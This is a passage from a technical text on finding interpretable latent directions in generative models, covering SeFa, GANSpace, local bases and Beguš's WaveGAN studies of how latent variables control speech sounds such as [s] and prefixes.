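so n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that ‖An‖² = λ, which means that the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue comes next, and so on. In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into style values, and SeFa can stack the matrices of several layers into one.

If a matrix A has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 45, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 5. Changing either latent variable alone by 1 gives a squared response of 25, so the two look equally important when changed separately. But raising both by some amount gives nine times the squared response of raising one and lowering the other by that amount.

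SeFa and GANSpace are more closely related than they look. Suppose GANSpace analyses the activations Az + b of a linear layer, with z a standard Gaussian. Their covariance is AAᵀ, so a principal component v satisfies AAᵀv = λv. The regression back to z then gives a direction proportional to Aᵀv, and

AᵀA(Aᵀv) = Aᵀ(AAᵀv) = λAᵀv

so this direction is an eigenvector of AᵀA, as in SeFa. For BigGAN's first linear layer, the two methods should therefore agree apart from sampling error. They differ on StyleGAN, where GANSpace measures how widely w spreads and ignores what the generator does with it, while SeFa measures how strongly the style values respond to w and ignores which values of w are common.

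Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge the top 50 directions at each of three levels in five generators, which made anime faces, cats, cars, churches and street scenes. The table shows the totals across all five generators.

| Layers | Directions judged | Obvious change | Meaningful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (0–1) | 250 | 61 | 60 |
| Middle (2–5) | 250 | 120 | 93 |
| Top (6 onwards) | 250 | 220 | 170 |

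(The published caption gives the last two counts in the opposite order, which would mean that some directions were meaningful without causing any obvious change.) The judges found most of the directions that caused an obvious change meaningful, but these meaningful directions were only 43 per cent of all those tested.

In a comparison on StyleGAN faces, people thought SeFa changed the intended attribute better than GANSpace in 59 per cent of cases. SeFa also did slightly better on a classifier's attribute scores, 0.38 against 0.33. Image quality was almost the same.

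### Directions that a network can tell apart

A third criterion comes from a guessing game. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, reasoned that if a network can easily tell which direction someone moved in, the directions probably don't interfere with one another. They train a set of K directions together with a recogniser and leave the generator unchanged:

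1. Draw a code z, choose one of the K directions at random, and draw a step ε between −6 and 6. Steps smaller than 0.5 in size become 0.5.
2. Generate one image from z and another from z plus ε times the direction.
3. Show both images to the recogniser, which guesses the direction and the step.
4. Adjust the directions and the recogniser to reduce the loss, which is the cross-entropy for the choice of direction plus 0.25 times the absolute error in the step.

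This resembles InfoGAN's Q-network, except that the recogniser compares two images and the generator is not trained alongside it. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise they grow very long. A huge step in a given direction sends every code to nearly the same image, which makes the direction trivial to recognise. The second part of the loss also discourages this collapse, since the recogniser can't estimate the step size from an image that doesn't change with it.

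For the human evaluation, eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision looked at each direction applied to ten random codes. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently across the codes and affected a single factor that was easy to interpret. The first three rows below show how often the recogniser identified the direction, and the last three show the share of interpretable directions.

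| Measure | Directions | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | Random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Recognised | Coordinates | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Recognised | Trained | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Interpretable | Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Interpretable | Coordinates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Interpretable | Trained | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

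The method clearly helped on digits and anime faces. On celebrity faces, training raised the recogniser's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, but the directions were hardly more interpretable than random ones. The gap between accuracy and interpretability was even starker for random directions on anime faces, where the recogniser identified 85 per cent of them correctly but people found none interpretable.

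With BigGAN on ImageNet, the plain coordinates did almost as well as the trained directions. The earlier argument that coordinates are no better than random directions does not apply to BigGAN, which splits z into chunks and sends each chunk to a different block of the network (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*). A single coordinate therefore enters at one depth, while a random direction enters at every depth. Most of the interpretable coordinates changed colour or texture, and most of the interpretable random directions zoomed in or out.

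Making the recogniser's task easier can make the directions less interpretable. With only 15 directions to tell apart in BigGAN, the recogniser was 99 per cent accurate, but just 30 per cent of the directions were interpretable. With 120, accuracy fell to 85 per cent and interpretability rose to 69 per cent. Voynov and Babenko suggest that with few directions, the recogniser can succeed even if each direction mixes several features.

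Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Disentangled Manifolds in GANs*, extended the method by applying a second direction to the already shifted code and having the recogniser identify both. They note that recognition accuracy can't measure disentanglement, so they also report perceptual path length, a measure from Karras and colleagues that divides a path through latent space into short segments and adds up the visible differences between them. A long path can indicate a problem, such as a feature that appears halfway but is absent at both ends. On anime faces, Lu and colleagues reduced the path length from 179 to 100, while recognition accuracy barely changed. Almost all of the reduction came from a separate part of their training, which keeps steps of different sizes pointing the same way. A shorter path may also mean only that the image changes less.

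### Why none of the three criteria measures meaning

SeFa failed to find a direction for glasses in a ProGAN trained on celebrity faces, even though glasses are easy to see and name. Shen and Zhou attribute this to glasses being too small a variation to give a large value of ‖An‖². A direction can also produce a large response in the first layer without changing the image much. If later layers did not use the second number that the example matrix produces, only the matrix's first row, (3, 0), would matter. The best direction would then be the first coordinate, with a squared response of 9, while SeFa's top direction would get only 4.5.

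For w, the answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling the first number in w and halving the first column of A leaves the style values, and therefore every image, unchanged. But the rows of A become (1.5, 0) and (2, 5), and SeFa's top direction, converted back to the original units, moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.21, 0.98). GANSpace has the same weakness, because doubling one number in w quadruples its variance. Two generators that make identical images from every z can therefore have different "most important" directions.

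Both methods also return perpendicular directions within the space they analyse. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose Voynov and Babenko's approach partly because meaningful directions don't have to be perpendicular. In ProGAN, the InterFaceGAN directions for gender and glasses had a cosine similarity of 0.52, so a set of perpendicular directions can't include both.

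Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace edits could be highly entangled and that replacing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) improved them. ICA looks for directions along which the codes vary independently. If w were exactly Gaussian, ICA could not choose between rotated sets of directions, so its advantage must come from how w differs from a Gaussian.

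A recogniser could perfectly tell apart two directions that each mix smiling with age, so Voynov and Babenko's loss doesn't rule out such mixtures. Their training may often avoid them anyway. InfoGAN's codes can likewise be readable and still mix features.

### Naming directions afterwards

A person still has to choose which directions to show and name them. In GANSpace's interface, a user moves sliders, chooses a range of layers and types in a name. An 18-layer StyleGAN2 has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so the 512 components give about 87,500 possible controls. With so many, readers can learn little from a gallery of good ones about how often the method succeeds. The judgments collected by Shen and Zhou and by Voynov and Babenko are more informative because they include the failures.

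A direction can also change more than its name suggests. In GANSpace, making a car more "sporty" tended to put it on an open road, and a "family" car tended to appear in woods or on city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the backgrounds in marketing photographs. Pushing a "gender" edit to its male extreme seemed to place the person in front of a microphone.

Shen and Zhou's comparison with InterFaceGAN contains an even clearer example. They moved 2,000 ProGAN faces along each direction and measured the average change in several attribute scores:

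| Direction | Change in gender | Change in age | Change in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN, gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, glasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SeFa, "gender" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa, "glasses" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

The two SeFa rows are identical because both names refer to the same direction. Shen and Zhou also describe age and glasses as sharing a direction, but judging by the scores, the direction in these rows mostly changes gender and age and has little effect on glasses. In the conference version, *Closed Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2021), SeFa did better on smiling, changing the score by 0.42, compared with 0.60 for InterFaceGAN.

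Researchers can test a direction's name by doing more than looking at a few edited images. Voynov and Babenko found a BigGAN direction that seemed to remove the background, turning it white and leaving the main object unchanged. They used the white pixels as labels to train another network to separate objects from backgrounds. On real photographs, this network had a mean error of 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with other methods that used the same amount of labelling. This result would be hard to explain if the direction did not remove backgrounds.

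Another option is to name a change before looking for a path that produces it. *ContraCLIP* (2022) starts with pairs of contrasting sentences and trains paths so that the images change in the way the sentences differ. The user no longer has to guess what a path means, but the method replaces labels with a network that compares images with text, and that network's mistakes can affect the paths.

### The same edit on different faces

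Härkönen and colleagues found that their head-rotation edit worked on every head they tried. Their "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child. Make-up edits worked on female faces but did little or nothing to male ones, and the results of "baldness" and "white hair" also depended on the starting face. In BigGAN, one component controlled zoom in every category they tested, while a direction that made images bluer could suggest winter in one category and night in another.

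These differences affect how edits combine. The wrinkles edit, for example, interacts with any edit that turns a child into an adult. Härkönen and colleagues also combined a masculinity component with an age component. The two acted independently over most of the range, but the generator did not produce a masculine little boy.

So the claim "this direction controls wrinkles" is incomplete without the kinds of faces and the step sizes for which it holds. The range may be very wide for head rotation, but we can't assume the same for other features.

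### Local bases and curved paths

If a single direction doesn't suit every code, one remedy is to calculate new directions at each code. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, did this for StyleGAN2's w:

1. Take a code z and compute w.
2. Compute J, the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to z.
3. Find pairs of unit vectors u in z and v in w for which Ju = σv, using singular value decomposition. The v vectors with the largest σ form the "local basis" at w.

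A small random change to z, with standard deviation c in each coordinate, moves w by approximately J times that change. The nearby w vectors therefore have covariance c²JJᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the v vectors. So GANSpace would find the local basis if it sampled only codes close to the starting one.

To follow a curved path, the method takes a short step along u in z, computes a new local basis, and continues along the new v most nearly parallel to the old one. Every point on the path comes from a z, so the path stays within the region of w that the mapping network can reach. A long straight step in w may leave that region.

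Choi and colleagues moved w a distance of 12 along the first two directions from each method. The GANSpace and SeFa images deteriorated badly, while those from the local basis deteriorated much less. The Fréchet inception distance over 10,000 edited images showed the same pattern. The global methods scored well at small steps, but their scores worsened sharply at large ones. In one example, GANSpace's glasses direction also began to raise the head, but the most similar local direction did not.

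This seems to conflict with the BigGAN zoom experiment in which Jahanian and colleagues got more realistic images from straight walks than from curved ones. The results probably differ because Jahanian and colleagues trained their curved walks to match a target image, with nothing to keep the codes in a familiar region, whereas Choi and colleagues designed theirs to stay in one.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much the local bases vary. They calculated the angles between the space spanned by the top few local directions at one w and the corresponding space at another. These spaces were very similar for codes close together and much less similar for codes drawn at random, though still more alike than random spaces. GANSpace's components were closer to a typical local basis than two local bases were to each other, much as an average is usually closer to individual values than they are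 to one another. A global direction can therefore be a reasonable compromise across faces even if it isn't right for any particular one.

These angles describe only the mapping network. They show that the directions in which w can easily move vary from point to point, but a fixed direction in w could still have the same effect on the image everywhere. Evidence against this has to come from the images, such as the faces on which the wrinkles edit had no effect.

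Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, object to directions that take no account of the starting code, and train curved paths from the outset. Each path follows the slope of a function of the form

f(z) = Σ [exp(−γ‖z − q‖²) − exp(−γ‖z + q‖²)]

The sum runs over several points q and widths γ, which are learned in training. With γ = 1 and a single point q = (1, 0), the slope points directly right at the code (0, 0) and almost straight down at (1, 1), towards q in both cases. If γ is very small, the slope is close to 4γq everywhere and the path is nearly straight, so straight directions are a special case.

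Tzelepis and colleagues train the paths with Voynov and Babenko's guessing game and report steeper and more disentangled changes than with straight directions. In the supplement, they show that adding more pairs of points makes the paths easier to recognise, which they take as a sign that the paths are more likely to be interpretable. This is weak evidence, because the recogniser also did well on meaningless directions for anime faces. More flexible paths have more ways to be recognisable, whether or not they correspond to anything a person would name.

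Local methods also make it harder to define a control. Choi and colleagues followed a text-based direction for "old" along a straight path, which added only wrinkles before the image broke down. Curved paths guided by the same direction produced several kinds of older face, depending on the step size. This variety can be useful, but it means a direction and a distance no longer determine the result.

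In *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026) raise a related difficulty with flow models: a linear approximation around one point is easy to find but reveals little or nothing about how the whole system behaves. They instead learn a new space in which the entire generation process is approximately linear, and look for editing directions there.

### LatentGandr: local controls in people's hands

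LatentGandr, the 2026 tool from Li and colleagues, divides the latent space into neighbourhoods and gives each its own controls. It works in four stages:

1. Estimate how many dimensions the codes really occupy, by measuring how their spread grows with the size of the neighbourhood. Spread along a real dimension grows in proportion to the radius, spread due to curvature grows with its square, and noise stays about the same.
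2. Cover the codes with overlapping balls of a suitable radius.
3. Apply PCA separately inside each ball.
4. Show the balls as a map of thumbnail images. When the user picks one, display grids of images that vary along pairs of its local components.

On a StyleGAN2 trained on wild animals, six local components described the codes more accurately than eight global ones. To test whether this helps people, Li and colleagues had fifteen university students each try to recreate the same six target images with LatentGandr and with GANSlider, which has one slider for each global component. Both tools offered eight components.

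The students got about equally close to the targets with either tool, but LatentGandr took more time and interactions. They found it easier to choose a good starting point with LatentGandr and easier to make fine adjustments with GANSlider. Closeness was measured as the distance between style values, which may not match what people see. Some of LatentGandr's images looked more like the target despite being further from it by this measure.

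Despite the better mathematical fit, students still found it somewhat unclear what the sliders in both tools did, especially when one slider changed several features or two sliders had overlapping effects. Some asked for labels such as "ears" or "eyes". Eight labels might be enough for GANSlider, but LatentGandr would need a new set for each neighbourhood.

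## Switching speech sounds on and off by sign and size

Most of the edits described so far keep codes fairly close to their usual values, because images tend to break down when a code moves too far. Chen and colleagues went to twice the training range with InfoGAN. The linguist Gašper Beguš went much further with speech. He set one latent variable of a WaveGAN to −25, although training had used only values between −1 and 1, and 96 of 100 outputs contained the sound he was looking for.

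### Syllables with and without [s]

English speakers release a puff of air, called aspiration, after the p, t or k at the start of a word like "pit". Aspiration nearly disappears after [s] (square brackets mark a speech sound), as in "spit". Phoneticians usually measure it by the time between the release of the consonant and the start of the vowel's regular vibration.

Beguš (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, trained a WaveGAN on 5,463 clips cut from recordings of American English speakers. In 4,930 of them, a word began with p, t or k followed by a vowel, and in the other 533, [s] came before the consonant. Aspiration averaged 57 milliseconds without [s] and 25 with it. The network received the audio without labels or transcriptions.

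Beguš stopped training after 12,255 steps, when the outputs first became clear enough to measure reliably, whereas Donahue and colleagues trained their WaveGANs for 200,000 steps. Stopping early suited Beguš's aim of comparing the network with children learning to speak, but the results therefore come from a partly trained network.

### Seven variables linked to [s]

The search for the variables that control [s] had four steps:

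1. Generate 3,800 outputs from random codes and mark by hand which ones contain [s]. There were 271, or 7.1 per cent.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts [s] from the 100 latent variables. If p is the probability of [s], the linear version is log(p/(1 − p)) = b + b₁z₁ + … + b₁₀₀z₁₀₀.
3. Pick the variables with the steepest slopes.
4. Set those variables to chosen values, generate new outputs and check them for [s].

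Beguš fitted six versions of the regression. Some allowed nonlinear relationships, but the fitted relationships were mostly linear. Two other statistical methods also ranked the same seven variables at or near the top.

| Variable | Slope | Sign that favours [s] |
|---|---|---|
| z5 | 1.37 | Positive |
| z11 | −1.36 | Negative |
| z49 | −1.36 | Negative |
| z74 | −1.33 | Negative |
| z29 | −1.32 | Negative |
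| z26 | 1.29 | Positive |
| z14 | 1.27 | Positive |

The signs have no meaning in themselves, because training can't detect a reversed variable any more than it can detect a rotated latent space.

In this regression, a code with every variable at zero has a 0.2 per cent chance of producing [s]. Moving z11 to −1 multiplies the odds by 3.9, but they remain very low. So [s] mostly appears when many variables raise its odds together. Beguš chose seven variables because the slopes drop steeply after the seventh, but he describes the cut-off as somewhat arbitrary.

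### How reliably a setting produces [s]

Beguš first set each of the seven variables to 1 or −1, whichever favoured [s], then tried z11 alone at much larger values. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) describe the effect of setting z11 to −1 in the same network only as modest.

The "predicted" column below is a rough calculation from the published slopes, to test whether effects on the log-odds simply add. It assumes that the contributions of the variables left random follow a bell curve, with its width set to reproduce the 7.1 per cent for random codes.

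| Setting | Predicted share with [s] | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 7% | 271 of 3,800 |
| z11 at −1 | 12% | Modest increase |
| All seven at 1 or −1 | 81% | 73 of 100 |
| z11 at −15 | Over 99% | 87 of 100 |
| z11 at −25 | Over 99% | 96 of 100 |

Within the training range, adding the effects on the log-odds works fairly well. The margin of error on 73 out of 100 is about 9 percentage points, although the 73 include some outputs whose sound only resembled [s]. Adding probabilities would work much worse. If each variable alone raises the chance of [s] by about 5 points, seven of them should raise it from 7 to only about 43 per cent. Whether the effects add therefore depends on the scale, as it did with the invented smile scores.

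By the same calculation, the seven variables account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the log-odds across random codes, which supports Beguš's caution about the cut-off.

Outside the training range, the regression overestimates how often [s] appears. Extending its slope for z11 to −15 predicts [s] in practically every output, but [s] was missing from 13 of 100. No single variable is a reliable switch for [s] inside the training range, and z11 becomes one only far outside it.

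Beguš also checked whether the regression had found the right variables. He set 31 variables, one at a time, to 4.5 or −4.5 and made 100 outputs for each, using the same random values for the other 99 variables every time. Variables with steeper slopes generally produced more [s], and several with shallow slopes left the rate near 7 per cent.

Some variables were exceptions. At 4.5 or −4.5, z41 and z98 often produced [s], although their hiss faded out within the training range. The regression used only codes from the training range, so it underestimated their effect outside it. Beguš suspects that [s] is a side effect of something else in such cases. Another variable, z14, worked best at about 2.5, and at 4.5 it produced a noise between [s] and aspiration.

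### Turning the hiss up and down

To see how the loudness of [s] changed, Beguš moved each of the seven variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5 and held the other 99 fixed. He repeated this with different random values for the fixed variables and analysed the 29 sets in which [s] appeared at least once. As a variable moved away from the end that favours [s], the [s] became quieter and then disappeared.

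This could have been a general drop in volume, so Beguš compared the loudest point of the hiss with the loudest point of the vowel. The hiss weakened relative to the vowel for six of the seven variables, but for the seventh, z74, the trend was not statistically significant.

The loudness changed little once a variable passed about 3.5 in the direction that favours [s]. The decibel scale may explain part of this flattening. Even if the amplitude grew in proportion to the variable, going from 3.5 to 4.5 would add only about 2 decibels.

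The value of z11 at which the hiss disappeared differed between starting codes. Beguš suggests that z11 interacts with other features. It may, but additive effects could produce the same pattern, because a louder hiss needs more steps to disappear even if every step reduces it by the same amount.

The seven variables also affected the character of the hiss. Beguš measured where its energy lay across the frequencies, and how symmetrically and sharply that energy was concentrated. The measurements were generally similar across the seven variables just before the hiss vanished, but some variables gave clearly different results at 4.5 or −4.5. Beguš concludes that the variables control [s] together and that each probably also has its own phonetic function.

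### The side effect on aspiration

The variables that control [s] also affect aspiration, the puff of air after a consonant. As [s] faded from the outputs, aspiration appeared. English requires this entanglement, because if the two effects simply added, putting [s] in front of "pit" would leave the puff of air unchanged and the result would sound wrong.

The network learned this dependency only partly. Beguš inspected 2,000 outputs from random codes and measured aspiration in all 156 that had the [s] sequence and in 158 that didn't. Aspiration averaged 39 milliseconds with [s] and 61 without, or 1.6 times as long, compared with 2.3 times in the training clips.

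In 19 of the 156 outputs with [s] (12 per cent), aspiration lasted longer than in any training clip with [s]. It lasted up to 109 milliseconds in the outputs, compared with at most 65 in training. Slow speech doesn't explain this, because aspiration in the three most extreme outputs lasted between 0.89 and 1.91 times as long as the [s] itself, while the highest ratio in training was 0.77. These outputs came from ordinary codes, so over-range values can't have caused the errors.

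Beguš points out that children learning English sometimes make the same mistake. The network also produced a few outputs with [s] directly before a vowel, or with two consonants such as p and t in a row. Neither sequence occurred in training. Such outputs were rare, about two in 3,000, but they suggest that the network can sometimes recombine individual sounds.

### One variable for a prefix

The link between a feature and a variable was much tighter in the second study. Beguš (2020), in *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations in speech*, trained a WaveGAN on just 270 recordings of invented words, all read by one speaker. Many words appeared both with and without a prefix, such as "rinu" and "enrinu", or "jalu" and "onjalu". The prefix vowel depends on the next vowel in the word, a pattern linguists call vowel harmony. The prefix has "e" before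 vowels made with the tongue forward, such as "i", and "o" before others.

Beguš transcribed 500 outputs, though about 25 were too unclear to transcribe reliably. About 42 per cent of the 500 had a prefix. In the regression, z16 predicted a prefix much more strongly than any of the other 99 variables. With z16 set to −4.5, all 100 new outputs had a prefix, and with z16 set to 4.5, only one did.

Beguš suggests that a network learns to represent a feature with one variable faster when the data are less varied. But the prefix network also trained for longer, with about 25,000 passes through its small collection compared with about 700 for the [s] network, so we can't separate the effects of the data and training time by comparing the two studies.

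Another variable, z17, controlled the first vowel after the prefix, with negative values giving front vowels and positive values giving back vowels. Beguš then set z16 to −2.5 to force a prefix and moved z17 from −6 to 6 in steps of 1, holding the other variables fixed, and repeated this with 60 sets of values for those variables. As z17 rose, the vowel after the prefix changed from almost always front to almost always back, and the vowel of the prefix usually changed with it.

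This is a case where two controls interact and the result is still predictable. Give an output a score of 1 if it has an "o" prefix and 0 if it doesn't, and start from a word like "rinu":

| Change | Expected form | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No prefix, front vowel | 0 |
| Prefix only | "e" prefix, front vowel | 0 |
| Back vowel only | No prefix, back vowel | 0 |
| Both | "o" prefix, back vowel | 1 |

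The interaction is 1 because neither change alone produces an "o" prefix. Someone who knows the vowel harmony rule can predict this, but not by adding the separate effects.

The network followed the rule imperfectly, producing the right prefix vowel in 77 per cent of prefixed outputs from random codes. It did much better on a rule about neighbouring sounds, breaking it in 3 of 168 cases. That rule requires a consonant such as z or b to lose its voicing after a prefix.

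### Why values outside the training range can work

The following explanation is a derivation from WaveGAN's design, not an experimental result. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the latent variables, adds an offset and applies ReLU:

output = max(0, offset + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₀z₁₀₀)

Take three such units, with weights of 2, 1 and −3 on z11. For one code, call it A, the offsets and the other 99 variables contribute −4, 3 and 2 to the three units. For another code, B, they contribute 5, −2 and −1. The outputs of the three units are then:

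| z11 | Units with code A | Units with code B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 5, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 4, 0 | 7, 0, 0 |
| −1 | 0, 2, 5 | 3, 0, 2 |
| 10 | 16, 13, 0 | 25, 8, 0 |
| −10 | 0, 0, 32 | 0, 0, 29 |

When z11 is between −1 and 1, the two codes produce quite different patterns of activity. When z11 is −10, its contribution outweighs all the others, so only the third unit is active for both codes. If later layers turn that unit's activity into a hiss, both codes produce a loud hiss.

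Reversing the sign to 10 activates the other two units. In a purely linear network, this would produce the opposite change, but here it produces a different pattern, and its sound depends on how the later layers use those two units. The result might be aspiration or a louder vowel. With code B, the third unit is already at zero when z11 is zero, so there is no hiss to remove.

When z11 is zero, it contributes nothing, and the offset and the other variables determine the output. The feature can still be present, as with code A, where the third unit has an output of 2.

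A rough estimate shows how large a value has to be. A variable drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. If all the weights on a unit are about the same size, the combined contribution of the other 99 variables has a standard deviation of √(99/3) ≈ 5.7 times that size.

| Size of the chosen value | Its contribution, in standard deviations of the rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 0.8 |
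| 15 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 4.4 |

This fits the pattern for z11, which had a modest effect at −1 and a strong effect at −15 and −25. Trained weights differ in size, so the numbers are only a guide.

In the design that Donahue and colleagues describe, WaveGAN's first layer has 16,384 such units, arranged as 16 positions in time with 1,024 channels each. The later layers also use weighted sums, offsets and ReLU, except that the last one uses tanh instead of ReLU. No layer rescales its activity to a standard size.

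Once the activity is so large that the offsets hardly matter, doubling it in the first layer doubles it in every later layer until tanh limits it. Extreme latent values should therefore push the sound to its maximum amplitude. *Generative Adversarial Phonology* reports that when z11 was −25, the hiss reached maximum amplitude in every output with [s]. The argument would need to be modified for StyleGAN, which normalises the strength of each channel.

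The derivation explains how a large value of one variable can impose the same pattern on many different codes. It doesn't guarantee that the pattern will sound like speech, or that the variable has the same effect at ordinary values. Each variable has its own weights, so the seven variables for [s] should impose seven different patterns at extreme values. The differences in the hiss they produce when set to 4.5 may therefore reveal little about what they do between −1 and 1.

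Over-range values may also interfere with one another. When Beguš set z16 to −2.5 and moved z17 as far as 6, only 81 per cent of the outputs had a prefix. The setting of −2.5 may have been too weak, or large values of z17 may have reduced its effect. Measuring the rate with z16 at −2.5 and z17 at ordinary values would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Following z11 through the layers

Beguš and Zhou traced the effect of z11 inside the [s] network. They averaged all the channels after ReLU at each of the four layers between the first weighted sum and the final sound. This gave one curve over time for each layer, which they could compare with the final waveform and measure with ordinary phonetic software.

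The researchers moved the latent variable z11 from 5 to −15 in steps of 2 and held the other variables fixed. The first layer examined has 64 positions, each covering 16 milliseconds of sound. As z11 fell, four spikes grew in this layer, while the rest of the curve changed little. In the second layer, the spikes became a more detailed outline of the hiss. The third layer separated the hiss from the vowel more clearly. In the fourth, the hiss, the silence before the consonant's release and the vibration of the vowel were all visible.

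Measurements on 25 random outputs support the description of the fourth layer. Vowel length in that layer matched vowel length in the final sound almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.97. Pitch and loudness matched less closely, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.62. In the third layer, the correlation for loudness was 0.39, and the vowel's boundaries were too unclear to measure.

Timing and loudness therefore appear before finer details. This is partly unavoidable, because a layer with few positions can't directly represent fast vibrations. The third layer has 1,024 positions for about one second of sound, so it can't trace vibrations faster than about 500 cycles per second. It could still represent them indirectly, through differences between channels that are lost in the average.

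To look beyond the average, Beguš and Zhou generated 500 outputs with z11 at −15 and 500 with it at 15, and sorted the channels of the fourth layer into two groups by their activity. One group was active mainly during the hiss, while the other was active during both the hiss and the rest of the syllable. So even at this late stage, some channels that help make [s] also help make the vowel, which means the two sounds could interact.

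### How far the intervention supports a causal claim

Even the regression is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation. The computer draws every latent variable independently at random, so no hidden factor can affect both z11 and [s]. With 100 variables, some steep slopes could still arise by chance, but new outputs generated with the chosen variables set by hand make chance a very unlikely explanation for z11 and z16.

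The least reliable step is judging what each output contains. People identified [s] and the prefix by ear and from pictures of the sound, and the boundary between [s] and strong aspiration is not sharp. WaveGAN speech can also be hard to recognise, as the spoken digits showed. Labelling errors could make the rates at moderate settings less accurate, but they could hardly account for a change from 1 output in 100 with the prefix to all 100. Beguš and Zhou note that the labelling could be automated.

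Each set of results also describes a single trained network. Beguš and Zhou expect different variables to control [s] after another training run, and they report that the useful range of values differs between networks. Even within one run, the output of a given code can change as training continues. In the prefix network, Beguš followed one fixed code that produced something like "zilo" after 7,453 steps, "sulo" after 9,740, "fulo" after 14,900 and "tulo" after 20,990.

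## Speech networks with a code for each word

Beguš had to search through 100 latent variables to find the ones that controlled [s] or a prefix. InfoGAN avoids this search by reserving some variables as a code and training the generator so that a Q-network can recover the code from its output. In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš (2021) added a Q-network to WaveGAN, trained the model on unlabeled recordings of single words, and tested whether each code came to represent one word.

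### One-hot codes and binary codes

The generator still takes 100 numbers and returns about a second of sound. A few of the numbers form the code, and the others are random values between −1 and 1. In ciwGAN (categorical InfoWaveGAN) the code is one-hot, so four words need four entries: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. In fiwGAN (featural InfoWaveGAN) the code is binary, so four words need only two bits: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

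Here the Q-network and the discriminator are separate networks with the same design except for the last layer, whereas in InfoGAN they share most of their layers. Only the discriminator receives recordings of real speech, and the Q-network receives generated sounds. Each round of training updates the discriminator five times, then updates the generator to get better scores from the discriminator, and finally updates the generator and the Q-network together to reduce the Q-network's errors.

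This procedure doesn't require the code to represent words, so the generator could use it for any audible property, such as the pitch of the voice. Words are a good choice because they divide the recordings into groups that the Q-network can easily tell apart.

The interaction formula uses the network's outputs with neither control on, each on alone, and both on. All four cases occur in training with a binary code. A one-hot code always has exactly one entry on during training, so testing two entries together, or none, gives the network inputs unlike any it was trained on.

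*Latent Spacecraft*, an essay on art and language models by Beguš, Metahaven and Beguš, calls the binary code compositional and the one-hot code non-compositional. But a binary code is usefully compositional only if each bit has its own meaning, which the training objective doesn't require. Eight words can be paired with eight three-bit codes in 40,320 ways, and a perfect Q-network could read the code equally well with any of them. If the bits do come to stand for sounds, it must be because such a pairing is easier to learn.

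### Five words, then ten

Beguš took his recordings from TIMIT, a collection of American English sentences read by more than 600 speakers. He trained the first ciwGAN on 3,205 recordings of "oily", "rag", "suit", "water" and "year". For each code, he set the active entry to 2 instead of 1 and generated 100 outputs, using the same 100 sets of random values for every code. A phonetically trained speaker of American English, who was not an author and did not know the details of the experiment, transcribed the outputs. Beguš also analyzed their acoustics himself.

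| Word assigned to the code | Outputs with that word after 8,011 steps | After 19,244 steps | Most common other word after 8,011 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| rag | 98% | 92% | None |
| water | 84% | 78% | oily, 10% |
| suit | 72% | 74% | year, 21% |
| year | 70% | 71% | suit, 12% |
| oily | 26% | 37% | water, 61% |

The code assigned to "oily" produced "water" more than twice as often as "oily". Beguš chose it because "water" already had a better code and no other code produced "oily" as often. More training helped, but after 19,244 steps the code still produced "water" more often.

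The network confused "suit" with "year" and "water" with "oily", but almost never mixed up words from different pairs. It also produced words that were not in the training data. About 15 of the 84 outputs counted as "water" sounded like "watery", with a final vowel like the one in "oily". A few other outputs sounded like "sear", which has the [s] of "suit" and the rest of "year". The training data partly explain "sear", because the speaker pronounced "year" almost like "shear" in four recordings, but they contain nothing similar for "watery".

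A second ciwGAN learned ten words. With the active entry at 2, nine of the words each had a code that produced them, at rates ranging from 39 per cent of outputs for "oily" to 99 per cent for "greasy". The tenth word, "rag", had no code. It appeared most often under the code for "dark", in 21 per cent of outputs, perhaps because the two words have similar vowels. The remaining code had no matching word, and 63 of its 100 outputs were not recognisable as any of the ten.

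### Eight words in three bits

Beguš next trained a fiwGAN with three bits on eight words: "ask", "carry", "dark", "greasy", "like", "suit", "water" and "year". The same transcriber transcribed 100 outputs for each code with the active bits set to 2. Beguš alone judged the outputs with the active bits set to 15.

| Active bits | Most common words at 2 | Result at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | greasy 17%, like 17% | Cannot be raised |
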